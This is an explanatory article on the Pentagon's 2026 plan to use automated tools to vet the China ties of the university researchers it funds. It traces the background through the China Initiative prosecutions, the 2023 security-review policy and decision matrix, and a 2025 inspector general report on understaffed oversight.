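# The Pentagon's plan to use AI to vet the China ties of professors it funds

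## The plan and the terms needed to follow it

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It funds scientific research at US universities. Before making an award, and every year after it, Pentagon staff are supposed to check whether the researchers have ties to foreign governments that could put the work at risk. China is the main concern. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered its officials to look for software that could do part of this checking.

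Science-policy newsletters covered the order within days. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) brought it to general readers on 20 April 2026, in Military Times and Defense News. Defense News had obtained a May 2025 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, through an open records request. According to the article's text on the sister site C4ISRNET, the inspector general had found too few staff overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards. When asked about hiring more, a Pentagon official pointed to the January order.

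In that order, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to identify "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities". Automated vetting is software that checks people or proposals against lists and records and flags possible problems. Continuous monitoring repeats those checks after an award, as the records and lists change. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the Department of War's press release on the order, qualifies this task with "where practicable". This wording doesn't require AI, and a program that compared the names on a form with a blacklist would arguably satisfy it. The April headline's mention of AI seems to be based on the office's name and on a Pentagon statement about "advanced analytical tools to augment human expertise".

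The order also responds to Congress, not just to the inspector general. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), a statement from 9 January, lists automated vetting among the recommendations the committee made in a September 2025 report on Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors. The staffing problem explains why the Pentagon might want software, but the pressure to look harder at China came at least partly from Congress.

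### Why the military pays for research that anyone may read

Basic and applied research at universities makes up about 2% of the military's research budget. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation* puts the total for fiscal 2025 at $140.9 billion, most of it for building and testing systems. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a product in view, received $3.0 billion. Universities got $1.35 billion of that, more than companies or the Pentagon's own laboratories, and another $1.37 billion for applied research.

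Most of this research is public, so a rival's engineers can read it too. In *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research*, Bindu Nair (2024), the Pentagon's director of basic research, explained why the military funds it anyway. The military already develops known technologies in secret, but solving today's problems will not secure its future advantage. For that it wants radical ideas, which Nair argues come from creative people who take part in a worldwide scientific conversation. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, *The National Security Rationale for U.S. Funded Academic Research*, traces GPS, lithium batteries and night vision goggles to university work.

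Such work is officially called fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, unlike proprietary or classified work. The term comes from a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) explains that, under the directive, the results should be widely available, and the government should classify the research if national security demands a restriction. The Pentagon reaffirmed this policy in a May 2010 memorandum, which Aftergood thought might discourage habitual secrecy (*DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, 2010).

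Under this policy, the government has largely given up control over the results of fundamental research, so its security rules for that research deal with the people who produce them, professors included: who else pays them, where else they hold posts, and whom they work with. The Congressional Research Service also distinguishes controlling information from managing the risks of "certain relationships and behaviors".

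There is potentially a good deal to steal from a laboratory even if it publishes its results, because a paper contains only part of what the laboratory knows. Papers seldom record failed attempts or the knack of making a delicate sample, but a visitor can learn about both by working at the next bench. Before publication, the laboratory also has data that nobody outside has seen, and whoever sees a result first can build on it or patent it first. US counterintelligence officials list pre-publication results, proprietary techniques and people with access among the likely targets in NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025). A foreign state may also want the researcher more than the research, as a recruit who will set up a laboratory abroad and bring students along.

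The British government's security advisers say in CPNI's *Trusted Research Guidance for Academia* that collaboration can give a hostile state access to people, computer networks and sensitive projects without any espionage or hacking. Ordinary collaboration provides the same access, so rules strict enough to prevent it would also slow research. The Congressional Research Service treats slower research as a possible harm to security in itself.

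### Which foreign ties count

US law names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern. Funding from any of them attracts scrutiny, but security reviewers rely heavily on two narrower categories.

One term is "malign talent programme". Many governments run programmes to attract scientists, and joining one is not in itself an offence. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 defines the malign ones with a two-part test, which the Department of War (2026) reprints in its guidance to reviewers. First, the programme must offer the researcher some benefit, such as money, travel or an honorific title, in exchange for at least one of nine things. These include passing on non-public information without permission, recruiting other researchers, hiding membership from an employer or US funder, and accepting a contract that the researcher can leave only in extraordinary circumstances. Second,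 the sponsor must be a country of concern, an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on a Pentagon list. Whether a programme is malign therefore often depends on contract terms that a reviewer cannot see from a CV.

The other is the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to US-funded research. It is named after a section of the defence act for fiscal 2019. The current edition, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, has 130 institutions, of which 88 are in China, 33 in Russia and nine in Iran. Some are plainly military, such as the Rocket Force Command College. Others are large general universities, such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Moscow State, where many people do no military work. A second table lists six talent programmes, including China's Thousand Talents Plan,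 and also covers any other programme that meets the legal test.

### One award from proposal to progress report

Suppose a materials scientist at an American university wants Air Force money to study battery electrodes. The Air Force, like the research agency DARPA, is a component, meaning a part of the Pentagon that awards research money. The university tells the Air Force who is essential to the project, here the scientist and one senior colleague. These two are the covered individuals, and the review concerns their foreign ties. A student who runs routine measurements would probably not be a covered individual.

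Each covered individual files a disclosure listing their outside funding, positions and affiliations. The Pentagon now uses a form that several federal agencies share, according to the Association of American Universities' chronology *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

The Air Force first judges the proposal on its technical merit, and begins the security review only if it selects the project. Staff then follow a procedure that Nair set out in 2024, based on a 2023 policy still in force. They compare the disclosures with publicly available information, such as publications, CVs, university web pages or social media posts. They then consult the decision matrix, a table showing which foreign ties bar funding, which require mitigation and which need no action. It has columns for talent programmes, funding sources, patents and links to institutions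 on government lists, and for most purposes it covers the past five years.

If the scientist held an honorary post at Fudan until three years ago, the Department of War's 2026 matrix requires mitigation, meaning any step that reduces the risk as a condition of funding. Nair's examples range from awareness training and more frequent reporting to handing over foreign contracts for inspection, resigning from a post, or replacing the person on the project. If the scientist instead proposed doing the electrode experiments with a Fudan laboratory, the Air Force could not fund the project without a waiver on national security grounds. A past paper with a colleague at a Chinese university would require no action if the university was on no list and there were no other warning signs.

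Denials are meant to be rare. Nair described mitigation as the preferred course, with denial reserved for cases where the law requires it or nothing can reduce the risk. The university gets the reasons for a denial in writing and may challenge them, in which case the under secretary's office mediates.

Once funding begins, the university submits a yearly progress report naming the project's participants. The Air Force must check each year that none of them belongs to a malign talent programme, but the inspector general found that it had neglected to do so. If the Pentagon keeps its present procedure, automated vetting would most naturally help compare disclosures with public records before the award. Continuous monitoring would replace, or at least supplement, the yearly check.

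### What "China ties" can mean

The phrase in the April headline covers three different situations. The most common is a lawful, open collaboration. For example, a professor in Ohio writes a paper with a colleague in Nanjing, and the first page lists both names and both funders. The Department of War tells its reviewers that co-authorship is useful information but not, on its own, a sufficient reason to deny funding.

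Openness does not always prevent mitigation, though, because a co-author at a listed institution can trigger it. Reviewers use the list as it stands on the day of the review, so a collaboration that raised no objection when it began may count against the professor if the Pentagon has since added the partner's university. In 2024 Nair used "affiliation" only for posts that brought some reward or obligation, and called the rest "associations". The 2026 definition drops this distinction and counts a voluntary or honorary post with a government-connected institution as an affiliation.

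An undisclosed tie is one that the professor leaves off the form, such as a second salary, a laboratory abroad or a talent contract. The research may be ordinary, but the omission is wrong because the funder cannot judge a conflict it does not know about. A jury found the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whose case C4ISRNET recounts, guilty after he lied to Pentagon investigators about a Chinese talent programme. Some omissions are not lies, because people forget unpaid titles and forms have not always asked for them.

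Protected information includes unpublished data that belong to a university or sponsor, trade secrets, and classified designs. Passing it on can be a crime even if the person has disclosed every foreign contact or has no recorded link to China.

These situations leave different traces. Public databases list thousands of co-authored papers. A hidden post may show up as a mismatch between a professor's disclosure and, for example, a Chinese university's website. A professor who hands over a data file may leave no trace in any record that a grant office can search. Software that works from lists and publications will therefore find collaborations much more easily than theft, and someone still has to work out which of those collaborations, if any, hide something worse.

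### Main steps, 2018 to 2026

The earlier dates mostly follow the AAU chronology.

- 2018: Congress creates Section 1286, and the Justice Department starts the China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions.
- March 2019: the Pentagon asks applicants for research money for fuller disclosures.
- January 2021: President Trump signs a memorandum on research security for all federal agencies.
- August 2022: the CHIPS and Science Act defines malign talent programmes.
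- June 2023: the Pentagon adopts security reviews for fundamental research, with a decision matrix.
- May 2025: the inspector general reports on understaffed oversight of academic awards.
- September 2025: the House Select Committee on China publishes its report on Pentagon-funded papers.
- 7 January 2026: Michael's order calls for automated vetting.
- 9 March 2026: the Pentagon issues its current matrix, a date given in Columbia University's *DOD Researcher Disclosure Requirements*.
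- 20 April 2026: Military Times and Defense News report the plan.
- July 2026: the Pentagon releases the list of 130 institutions, as ExecutiveGov reported.
- August 2026: the Pentagon orders universities to audit their foreign ties, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).
- 19 October 2026: the Pentagon announces the results, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, reported; some of the 30 universities have cut ties, according to Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*.

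## 2018 to 2024: from criminal cases to security reviews of grants

The government first pursued hidden China ties through the criminal courts. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prioritize cases of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Its cases increasingly focused on academics and what they had failed to report, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Investigators had reason to look at universities. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering educators' magazine, points to the amount of research China needs for its plans in quantum communication, biotechnology and manufacturing.

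The Initiative produced 77 cases. According to C4ISRNET, about 30% of them involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required the disclosure, or the partner or funding did not exist. Juries found only one professor guilty, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, according to the article.

It also says, perhaps too strongly, that the government charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and dropped nearly all the charges. Courthouse News described the prosecutions of professors as having had "mixed results", and prosecutors did not drop every case that failed. In September 2021, for example, a federal judge threw out charges that a University of Tennessee professor had lied about Chinese ties when applying for NASA grants.

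Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames the errors on investigators' use of indirect evidence. He told C4ISRNET that they took a joint paper as a sign that two people had worked together directly or shared data, and that they mistook old ties for current ones. Critics of the 2026 plan fear that software would make the same mistakes.

### Charles Lieber and Gang Chen

Lieber had chaired Harvard's chemistry department, and his laboratory received more than $15 million in federal grants between 2008 and 2019, according to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *Former Harvard prof convicted on charges related to China ties*. Prosecutors said that in 2011 he agreed to become a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology and joined China's Thousand Talents Plan through the university. They thought he wanted a Nobel Prize, according to The Business Standard's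 *Harvard professor convicted by US jury of lying about China ties*.

Lieber's crime was hiding the arrangement. He lied to Pentagon investigators about the talent programme, and he concealed both his Wuhan income and a Chinese bank account from the tax authorities. In December 2021 a federal jury in Boston convicted him on six counts: two of making false statements to federal authorities, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report foreign bank accounts, according to JURIST's *Federal jury convicts Harvard professor of concealing ties to Chinese university* (2021). None of the counts involved passing research to China.

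Prosecutors made similar accusations against Gang Chen, a nanoengineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after his arrest in January 2021. They accused him of hiding several roles from MIT and the Department of Energy, which funded him. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), he had allegedly been an "overseas expert" for the Chinese government, a member of a Chinese university's advisory board, a reviewer of proposals for China's national science foundation, an adviser to China's scholarship council and a "Strategic Scientist" for a Chinese-owned enterprise, the same title that Lieber held in Wuhan. Prosecutors also alleged that Chen and his group had received $29 million from abroad alongside $19 million in US grants, according to Courthouse News. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in charge, told reporters that it was legal to collaborate with foreign researchers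 but illegal to lie about it.

More than 200 of Chen's MIT colleagues signed an open letter disputing that he had tried to hide anything. The Justice Department then interviewed more government officials and concluded that it could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial", according to *DOJ Dismisses Charge Against MIT Prof Of Concealing Ties To China*, an article in Crime and Justice News. A judge dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022 (Thomas, 2022). The National Academies noted that prosecutors had by then acknowledged that Chen had not unlawfully concealed information from the government.

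The two men's ties looked alike on paper. To convict either man, prosecutors had to show that he was obliged to tell someone the truth about his ties and had knowingly withheld it, which a list of affiliations can't establish.

The next month, after an internal review, the Justice Department dropped the Initiative's name and shifted its focus back to espionage and trade secrets. According to ASEE Prism, the Initiative had become so controversial that prosecutors in two cases had asked judges to bar any mention of it in court. Thomas cites surveys that found widespread anxiety among researchers.

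People still disagree about whether the Justice Department should have ended the China Initiative. Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department's China Initiative* argued that people who merely failed to disclose a tie and stole nothing should not face the full force of criminal law. Ellis (2022), in *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative Against Our Greatest Counterintelligence and Economic*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, replied that the Initiative had many successes, that advocacy groups and the media had misdescribed it, and that the government should revive it. These positions are partly compatible. About 70% of the Initiative's cases were not about academics' disclosures, so it could have worked well against spies and thieves while treating professors badly.

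### From the courtroom to the grant office

Unlike a prosecutor, a funding agency can ask about a foreign post before paying out any money, can make giving up the post a condition of the grant, and doesn't have to prove anyone's intent. But the agency first needs clear rules about what researchers must report, and the lack of them had weakened the Initiative's cases. Congress and the White House set most of these rules between 2018 and 2022.

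Congress first acted in 2018, when it passed Section 1286. According to Nair's slides on the policy, the section required the Pentagon to set up an initiative to protect intellectual property and key personnel, limit foreign influence exerted through talent programmes and similar channels, and train more Americans in the relevant fields. It also required the lists of institutions and programmes, but the Pentagon did not publish the first ones until June 2023.

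In October 2019 Michael Griffin, then the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote to universities about foreign influence. Years later, the Pentagon promised not to penalise researchers for activities they had believed acceptable before his letter.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on 14 January 2021, in the last week of his first term. It directed every agency that funds research to make researchers disclose possible conflicts of interest and conflicts of commitment, such as owing the same working time to two employers. The Biden administration withdrew a number of Trump-era measures but kept this one, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews for Universities*. In 2022 the administration issued guidance with 15 requirements. Under the guidance, agencies' measures should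 also bring enough benefit to justify the cost and burden.

Congress wrote a similar duty into the defence act for fiscal 2021, which made it hard for professors to argue that they had not been asked about Chinese grants. Each covered individual on an application must state the amount, type and source of all current and pending research support, certify that the statement is complete, and update it when the agency asks.

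In September 2021, before the rest of the Pentagon acted, DARPA set out its Countering Foreign Influence Program, which rated the risk from each key researcher on a scale from "Low" to "Very High".

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 barred members of malign talent programmes from federally funded projects. The Pentagon put off enforcing the bar until August 2024 to give universities time. From then on, it would also refuse money to any institution without a policy forbidding its researchers to join such programmes.

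### The policy of June 2023

On 8 June 2023 Heidi Shyu, who held Griffin's former post under President Biden, ordered every Pentagon component to run security reviews of the fundamental research it funds. Agencies had been asking researchers for more information for some time. The policy was new in spelling out how researchers could lose a grant because of their answers, according to *DOD to Screen Researchers for Risky Foreign Ties* (Ambrose, 2023).

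The policy came with two lists. One named five Chinese talent programmes and one Russian one. The other, which was shorter than today's, named institutions, including the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities close to the military. Almost all the institutions were already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist used in export control. Ambrose found two exceptions, an Iranian company and the Ocean University of China.

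DARPA has published its version of the review in enough detail to follow a proposal through it.

**Selection.** As in the Air Force example, the security review starts only after a proposal has been judged on scientific merit and a programme manager, the official who runs a line of research, has marked it as "selectable and recommended for funding". This order saves work, since most components reject many more proposals than they fund, and it should keep foreign ties out of the scientific judgement. The review covers key people from companies as well as universities if they are applying for a grant or cooperative agreement. According to a memorandum to staff that DARPA's director signed in December 2023, the agency does not collect or consider nationality or citizenship for the review.

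A security team then takes over from the scientists and reads each covered individual's profile on the standard federal application form, biographical sketch, and list of current and pending support. Researchers should report collaborations that bring them money, equipment or staff in the list of support, and other collaborations in the sketch.

Universities can correct mistakes. According to DARPA's FAQ, they should contact the contracting officer as soon as they see the need for a correction, and they then have five business days to send it. A forgotten honorary title is therefore fairly easy to fix at this stage, whereas under the China Initiative a researcher might have first heard about the omission from a prosecutor.

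The team assigns a rating by comparing its findings with the decision matrix. The 2023 matrix, since replaced by the 2026 version, had five levels. At DARPA, the higher the level, the more senior the official who made the decision.

| Level | Example from the 2023 matrix | Who at DARPA could accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation needed | No ties of the kinds in the matrix | Programme manager |
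| Mitigation suggested | Since October 2019, a paper with a co-author from an organisation on the Entity List | Programme manager, with a plan |
| Mitigation recommended | Chinese government funding between October 2019 and August 2022 | Office director, with a plan |
| Mitigation required | Chinese government funding now | Director or deputy director, with a plan |
| Prohibited | Membership of a malign talent programme after 9 August 2024 | Nobody |

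The outcome also depended on when a researcher had the ties. Partial funding from China led only to suggested mitigation if it ended before Griffin's letter, but to required mitigation if the researcher still had it. Read literally, the matrix had no row for Chinese funding that a researcher received after August 2022 but no longer had when applying, so a reviewer would have had to decide how to treat it.

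Co-authorship was harder still. In its answers, DARPA says that a joint paper is normally an "association", the weaker kind of tie, but becomes an "affiliation" if the co-author has received funding from a foreign institution or worked for one. Nearly every professor in China works for a Chinese institution, so on a literal reading almost any joint paper with one would be an affiliation. DARPA probably meant to ask whether the American applicant had taken foreign money or employment, which is closer to the definition in Nair's slides. A human reviewer could guess that, but someone would have to settle the meaning before a program could apply the rule.

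**Negotiation.** If the rating is anything from "suggested" to "required", the head of the relevant DARPA office meets the university's vice president for research and its security staff to tell them the result. The university and the researcher then draft a mitigation plan, usually in discussion with the programme manager and the contracting officer. The official with authority for that rating either approves the plan or returns it with comments for more negotiation. According to the University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects*, a plan may require the researcher to report foreign travel or suspicious enquiries about the work, keep some information separate, or end a collaboration. Only DARPA's deputy director or someone more senior can accept a risk without a plan.

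This work takes time. The policy says that a review should not delay an award if no mitigation is necessary, but it has no such provision for awards that require mitigation.

If DARPA and the university cannot agree on a plan at the "required" level, DARPA must refuse the award and notify the under secretary's office. A "prohibited" rating also means refusal, and DARPA allows no waiver. But the university can save the project by replacing the person, as long as the programme manager thinks the research would still work without them.

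When a university challenges a refusal, the under secretary's office may change the rating if it finds that DARPA misread the policy or applied it inconsistently. The case then goes back to DARPA, which may still decide not to fund the project even if the rating has changed.

DARPA reports its refusals to the under secretary's office and sends summaries of all its reviews twice a year. It also spot-checks awards it cleared without mitigation, in case the first review missed something.

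DARPA says it gives its assessments only to the institution and the researcher concerned, not to intelligence or law enforcement agencies. This is probably the clearest break with the China Initiative, because a professor with an awkward affiliation can discuss it with the funder without the rating going to a prosecutor. But making a false statement to a federal agency is still a crime, as it was in Lieber's case.

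### Where the Army differs

The 2023 policy was meant to ensure consistency, and according to DARPA's answers, every Pentagon organisation must now use the same matrix. But each component may build its own review around the matrix, as Crowell & Moring observed, and the results can differ considerably.

The University of Rochester tells its researchers that the Army Research Laboratory runs its own programme, with ratings from "High" to "Low" on four factors. The programme counts writing a paper or appearing on a conference panel with someone at a foreign institution as "collaboration". If a researcher has an ongoing collaboration with a person or institution from a "strategic competitor", the mitigation plan must give an assurance that it has ended or will end. DARPA also looks at papers and panels, but it calls them "time-honored aspects of academia" and does not exclude anyone on those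 grounds alone.

A chemist might be writing a series of papers with a group at a Chinese university that is on no blacklist. If the chemist had no other ties, DARPA might well have funded the work under the 2023 matrix without asking for anything. The Army laboratory would apparently want the collaboration to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's instruction that reviews should not discourage international research. Because the components differ, a single automated check for the whole Pentagon would need either different settings for different components or an agreement among them that the 2023 policy did not secure.

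Among civilian agencies, by contrast, the National Science Foundation does not consider co-authorship in its risk assessments, and the National Institutes of Health generally does not either, according to Rochester's comparison.

### The case of Song-Chun Zhu

Lawmakers could soon cite the case of Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), as a failure of vetting. Zhu left for Beijing in September 2020 and became director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works on AI that can learn tasks nobody has taught it. In November 2023 a Newsweek investigation found that he had led research funded by at least $30 million in US government grants.

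On 17 January 2024, the leaders of two House committees asked UCLA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation for documents. In its announcement, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), also called the House Select Committee on China, repeated Newsweek's finding that funding had continued while Zhu set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and joined a Chinese talent plan. The committee added that in 2021, the year after he left, the Office of Naval Research had made two grants worth $1.2 million to a project "once led by" him. In their letter, the lawmakers dated his membership of the Thousand Talents Plan to 2010 and accused the agencies of ignoring warning signs.

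UCLA did not respond to The Washington Times (2024), and the Pentagon declined to answer the newspaper's questions, saying that it deals directly with members of Congress. Rebecca Keiser, the National Science Foundation's head of research security policy, said that the agency was putting safeguards in place. She added that its analytics could already identify people who had not disclosed their membership of talent plans, and that it worked with its inspector general on such cases. In her quoted statement, she did not mention Zhu or say whether the analytics would have caught him in 2010. In a March 2024 memorandum, UCLA (2024) described a new campus security programme, which it connected to NSPM-33 and the funders' tighter reporting rules.

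The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Is US Funding Research to Help China Win the AI Arms* (2024) cited the affair, along with a government watchdog's report, as evidence that the vetting process was "broken". The affair is better evidence about the old process than the new one, because the Navy made its grants about two years before Shyu's policy. Public accounts don't show what Zhu had disclosed or what the Navy knew.

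Still, the 2023 rules might not have stopped the grants. If Zhu had joined the Thousand Talents Plan in 2010 and left it before October 2019, the matrix would only have suggested mitigation. It would have required mitigation if he was drawing a salary from a state-backed institute in Beijing, because that would have been current Chinese government funding. But the reviewers would have considered his salary only if the proposal named him as a covered individual. The committee's phrase "once led by" could mean that a colleague had taken over by 2021. If so, the Navy would have reviewed the colleague, and Zhu might have come up only as a former co-author.

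A review also would not have covered most of what Zhu took with him. According to a May 2023 Georgetown University report cited by The Washington Times, the Beijing institute had more than 30 foreign-trained scientists, many of them from Zhu's team at UCLA. Other UCLA researchers were still writing papers with the institute's staff, and none of this necessarily broke a rule.

Reviewers assess a researcher's ties as of the day of the security review, and a professor who passes in the spring can accept a job in Beijing in the autumn. Under the 2023 policy, the next scheduled check would be the yearly progress report, which would help only if someone at the Pentagon component read it.

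## May 2025: the inspector general's report on understaffed oversight

The Air Force and DARPA told the inspector general's evaluators that they had not done the required yearly check of whether researchers named in annual progress reports belonged to banned talent programmes. In a report dated 14 May 2025, the evaluators also found that two people were overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards and that the Pentagon had not asked for more staff, according to C4ISRNET.

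### A classified report and its redacted copy

The evaluation began a year earlier, under section 1223 of the defence act for fiscal 2024. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2024), a memorandum dated 20 May, announced that evaluators would assess how effectively the Pentagon had developed and implemented policies to protect academic research from foreign influence and other security threats. C4ISRNET reports mostly on implementation, meaning whether staff did what the policies required.

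The memorandum listed five bodies to examine: the Air Force, DARPA, Special Operations Command, and the offices of the under secretaries for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment. It did not list the Army or the Navy, although it allowed the evaluators to add other locations. The findings are therefore weak evidence about the Navy, which made the grants to Song-Chun Zhu's former project, or about the Army Research Laboratory, which has stricter rules on collaboration.

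The inspector general issued the report, numbered DODIG-2025-099, as a classified document. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists it among the evaluations withheld from the public because they contained too much classified or otherwise controlled information. A redacted copy has since appeared in the Pentagon's online reading room for freedom of information releases, according to the report's official web page, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025). The copy that Sternstein links to has a web address dated 30 January 2026, about three weeks after Michael's order. Sternstein calls the report "recently-declassified", though passages are still blacked out. The findings and figures below come from C4ISRNET's account of the report.

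### Nine minutes per award

Split evenly between two overseers, 27,000 awards come to 13,500 each. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 120,000 minutes, so an overseer who took no leave and attended no meetings could spend just under nine minutes a year on each award. Many awards have more than one covered individual. The battery project in the earlier example had two, which would have left less than four and a half minutes to consider each person's funding, posts and affiliations.

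Spending an hour a year on each award would take 13 or 14 people, and spending a full working day on each would take 108. At one working day per award, the two overseers would have covered about 500 a year and needed 54 years to get through them all.

The number two is in C4ISRNET's own words. The passage it quotes from the inspector general says only that the Pentagon had not "requested additional government full-time equivalent employees", so contractors may also have helped. The article also does not say whether all 27,000 awards were active at the same time.

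The Pentagon spent more than those nine minutes vetting a professor, because the components do the first review themselves. The two overseers presumably worked above the components, in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Nair's slides, the deputy secretary of defense directed this office in a December 2022 memorandum to ensure that the whole department implemented NSPM-33 consistently. The workload figure therefore measures central oversight and can't show how carefully a DARPA security team read a particular CV.

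An office with that job could test a sample of awards, look into the difficult ones and leave the rest to the components, instead of rereading every form. If 5% of awards needed a closer look, each overseer would have had 675 to review, with about three hours for each, which is tight but perhaps workable.

The inspector general may not have had such light oversight in mind, though. In the quoted passage, the missing employees were needed to "thoroughly review" something as well as to oversee the awards. C4ISRNET takes this to mean reviewing the researchers' disclosures, which it says went unchecked. If the overseers were supposed to give the disclosures a second reading, two people could not have done it. And if some components had skipped the first reading, those disclosures may have gone unread.

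### Missing documents and skipped checks

Light oversight also depends on the components keeping good records, but about 80% of the Air Force funding transactions the evaluators sampled lacked documents that can reveal foreign funding, outside employers or other possible conflicts of interest.

C4ISRNET does not report the size of the sample or how the evaluators chose it, so it is hard to say how far the figure applies to the rest of the Air Force's awards. If they had picked ten transactions at random and found eight incomplete, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, by the usual 95% standard. With 80 incomplete transactions out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Neither range would be valid if the evaluators deliberately picked transactions that looked risky. But if the sample was random, even 44% would mean that the Air Force lacked key documents for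 a large share of its transactions.

The documents may have been missing because a university never sent a form, a grants officer never asked for it, or the Air Force stored it somewhere the evaluators did not look. The Air Force may also have made some of the sampled awards under earlier rules, since the policy requiring security reviews was less than a year old when the evaluation began. That would be only a partial excuse, because the Pentagon had been asking applicants for fuller disclosures since March 2019.

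The evidence about the annual checks is stronger because it comes from the Air Force and DARPA themselves and does not depend on a sample. DARPA's lapse is more surprising than the Air Force's because DARPA has such a detailed procedure for reviews before an award.

The inspector general concluded cautiously that Pentagon agencies working with universities "could be at an increased risk of exposure to foreign influence". C4ISRNET does not mention any case in which a missing document had concealed a talent contract or a skipped check had let someone pass data to China. The findings cover whether staff followed the procedure, and do not show how many of the unchecked researchers had anything to hide. Even a complete set of forms would not show that, because researchers can lie on them.

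Pentagon officials seem to recognise that they know little about what the rules achieve. At a workshop on assessing research security, Jason Day of the Pentagon said there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025).

### What the Pentagon did with the findings

The inspector general made two recommendations. Neither the semiannual report nor C4ISRNET describes them, so it isn't clear whether the inspector general told the Pentagon to hire more people or only pointed out that it had not tried to.

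By 30 September 2025, Pentagon managers had apparently decided how to respond to both recommendations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's semiannual report footnotes evaluations that have a recommendation still awaiting a management decision, and this evaluation has no such footnote. But managers can decide what to do long before they do it. The inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to act on it or propose a suitable alternative, and "closed" only after verifying that they did the work.

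Defense News obtained the report and the Pentagon's response to a draft of it, but the April 2026 article does not describe what the response contained. The article quotes a newer statement in which the Pentagon said it was "aware of the OIG's findings" and that the directorates concerned were working with the under secretary's office "to address the items identified". The statement did not dispute the findings, and its wording suggests that the problems had not all been fixed eleven months after the report. When asked about more staff, an official cited the January order on automated vetting.

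### Comparison with the 2022 evaluation

The inspector general had examined the under secretary's office and DARPA once before. *Evaluation of Efforts by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2022) covered work done between May 2021 and May 2022. It assessed whether the under secretary's office monitored and mitigated foreign influence in the Pentagon's research and development programmes.

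The public parts of the report are fairly favourable. In November 2019 the under secretary's office formed a working group on protecting science and technology, which met every month and drew people from across the Pentagon. It wrote a standard template for protection plans. It also chose eleven priority areas, including hypersonics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, and had a protection plan for each. The evaluators checked this by reading the plans and the group's notes, and one of them sat in on a teleconference.

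The less favourable parts are mostly blacked out. In the summary of the main finding, the redactions begin straight after the word "However". The recommendations suggest some of what was wrong. The inspector general recommended that DARPA and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service update and implement their counterintelligence support plan. Such a plan sets out how counterintelligence staff will protect research programmes containing information whose loss would undermine the US military's advantage. By the time the report came out, DARPA and the investigative service had done enough for the inspector general to consider both recommendations closed.

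The good marks in 2022 and bad ones in 2025 don't establish that oversight declined, because the evaluators looked at different things. In 2022 they examined high-priority contracts and small-business research, and for the under secretary's office they mainly confirmed that certain groups, templates and plans existed. In 2025 they examined academic awards and found that staff had not carried out required checks. The same weakness may well have existed in 2022 without the evaluators finding it.

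The rules did improve between the two reports. In 2021, members of the working group noticed that a draft of the Pentagon's instruction on research integrity did not specify which parts of the Pentagon would be responsible for mitigating foreign influence. The instruction was to include NSPM-33's requirements on conflicts of interest and commitment. Shyu's June 2023 policy settled the question of responsibility for fundamental research by requiring each component to review the work it funds.

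Her policy also partly met a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In December 2020 it had told the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on financial and other conflicts of interest in grants. It had also asked for written procedures, with clear responsibilities, for dealing with researchers who failed to make required disclosures. The Air Force could hardly enforce such procedures in 2025 without the documents.

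### Which of these failures software could fix

Software could probably help most with the skipped annual checks. A program could compare the names in each progress report with the records available to the Pentagon as soon as the report arrived, even when staff had more urgent work, and alert an official if a report was late. The check would be only as reliable as those records, however, and a talent programme that requires its members to hide their participation is unlikely to publish a list of members.

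Reading the unread disclosures is also a reasonable task for a program, at least as a first pass. It could pick out the universities, companies and funding bodies on thousands of forms and compare them with the Section 1286 list much faster than two people could. This would find ties that researchers had reported but busy officials had overlooked. To find ties that researchers had left out, the program would need another source to compare with the forms.

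A program cannot read documents that the Air Force never collected. It could report that a form was missing, which would be useful because the Air Force seems not to have noticed or not to have acted. But someone would still have to ask the university for the form and decide whether to hold back money until it came. The program's designers would also have to make sure that it did not treat an empty file as a file with no matches, or it would clear the researchers the Pentagon knew least about.

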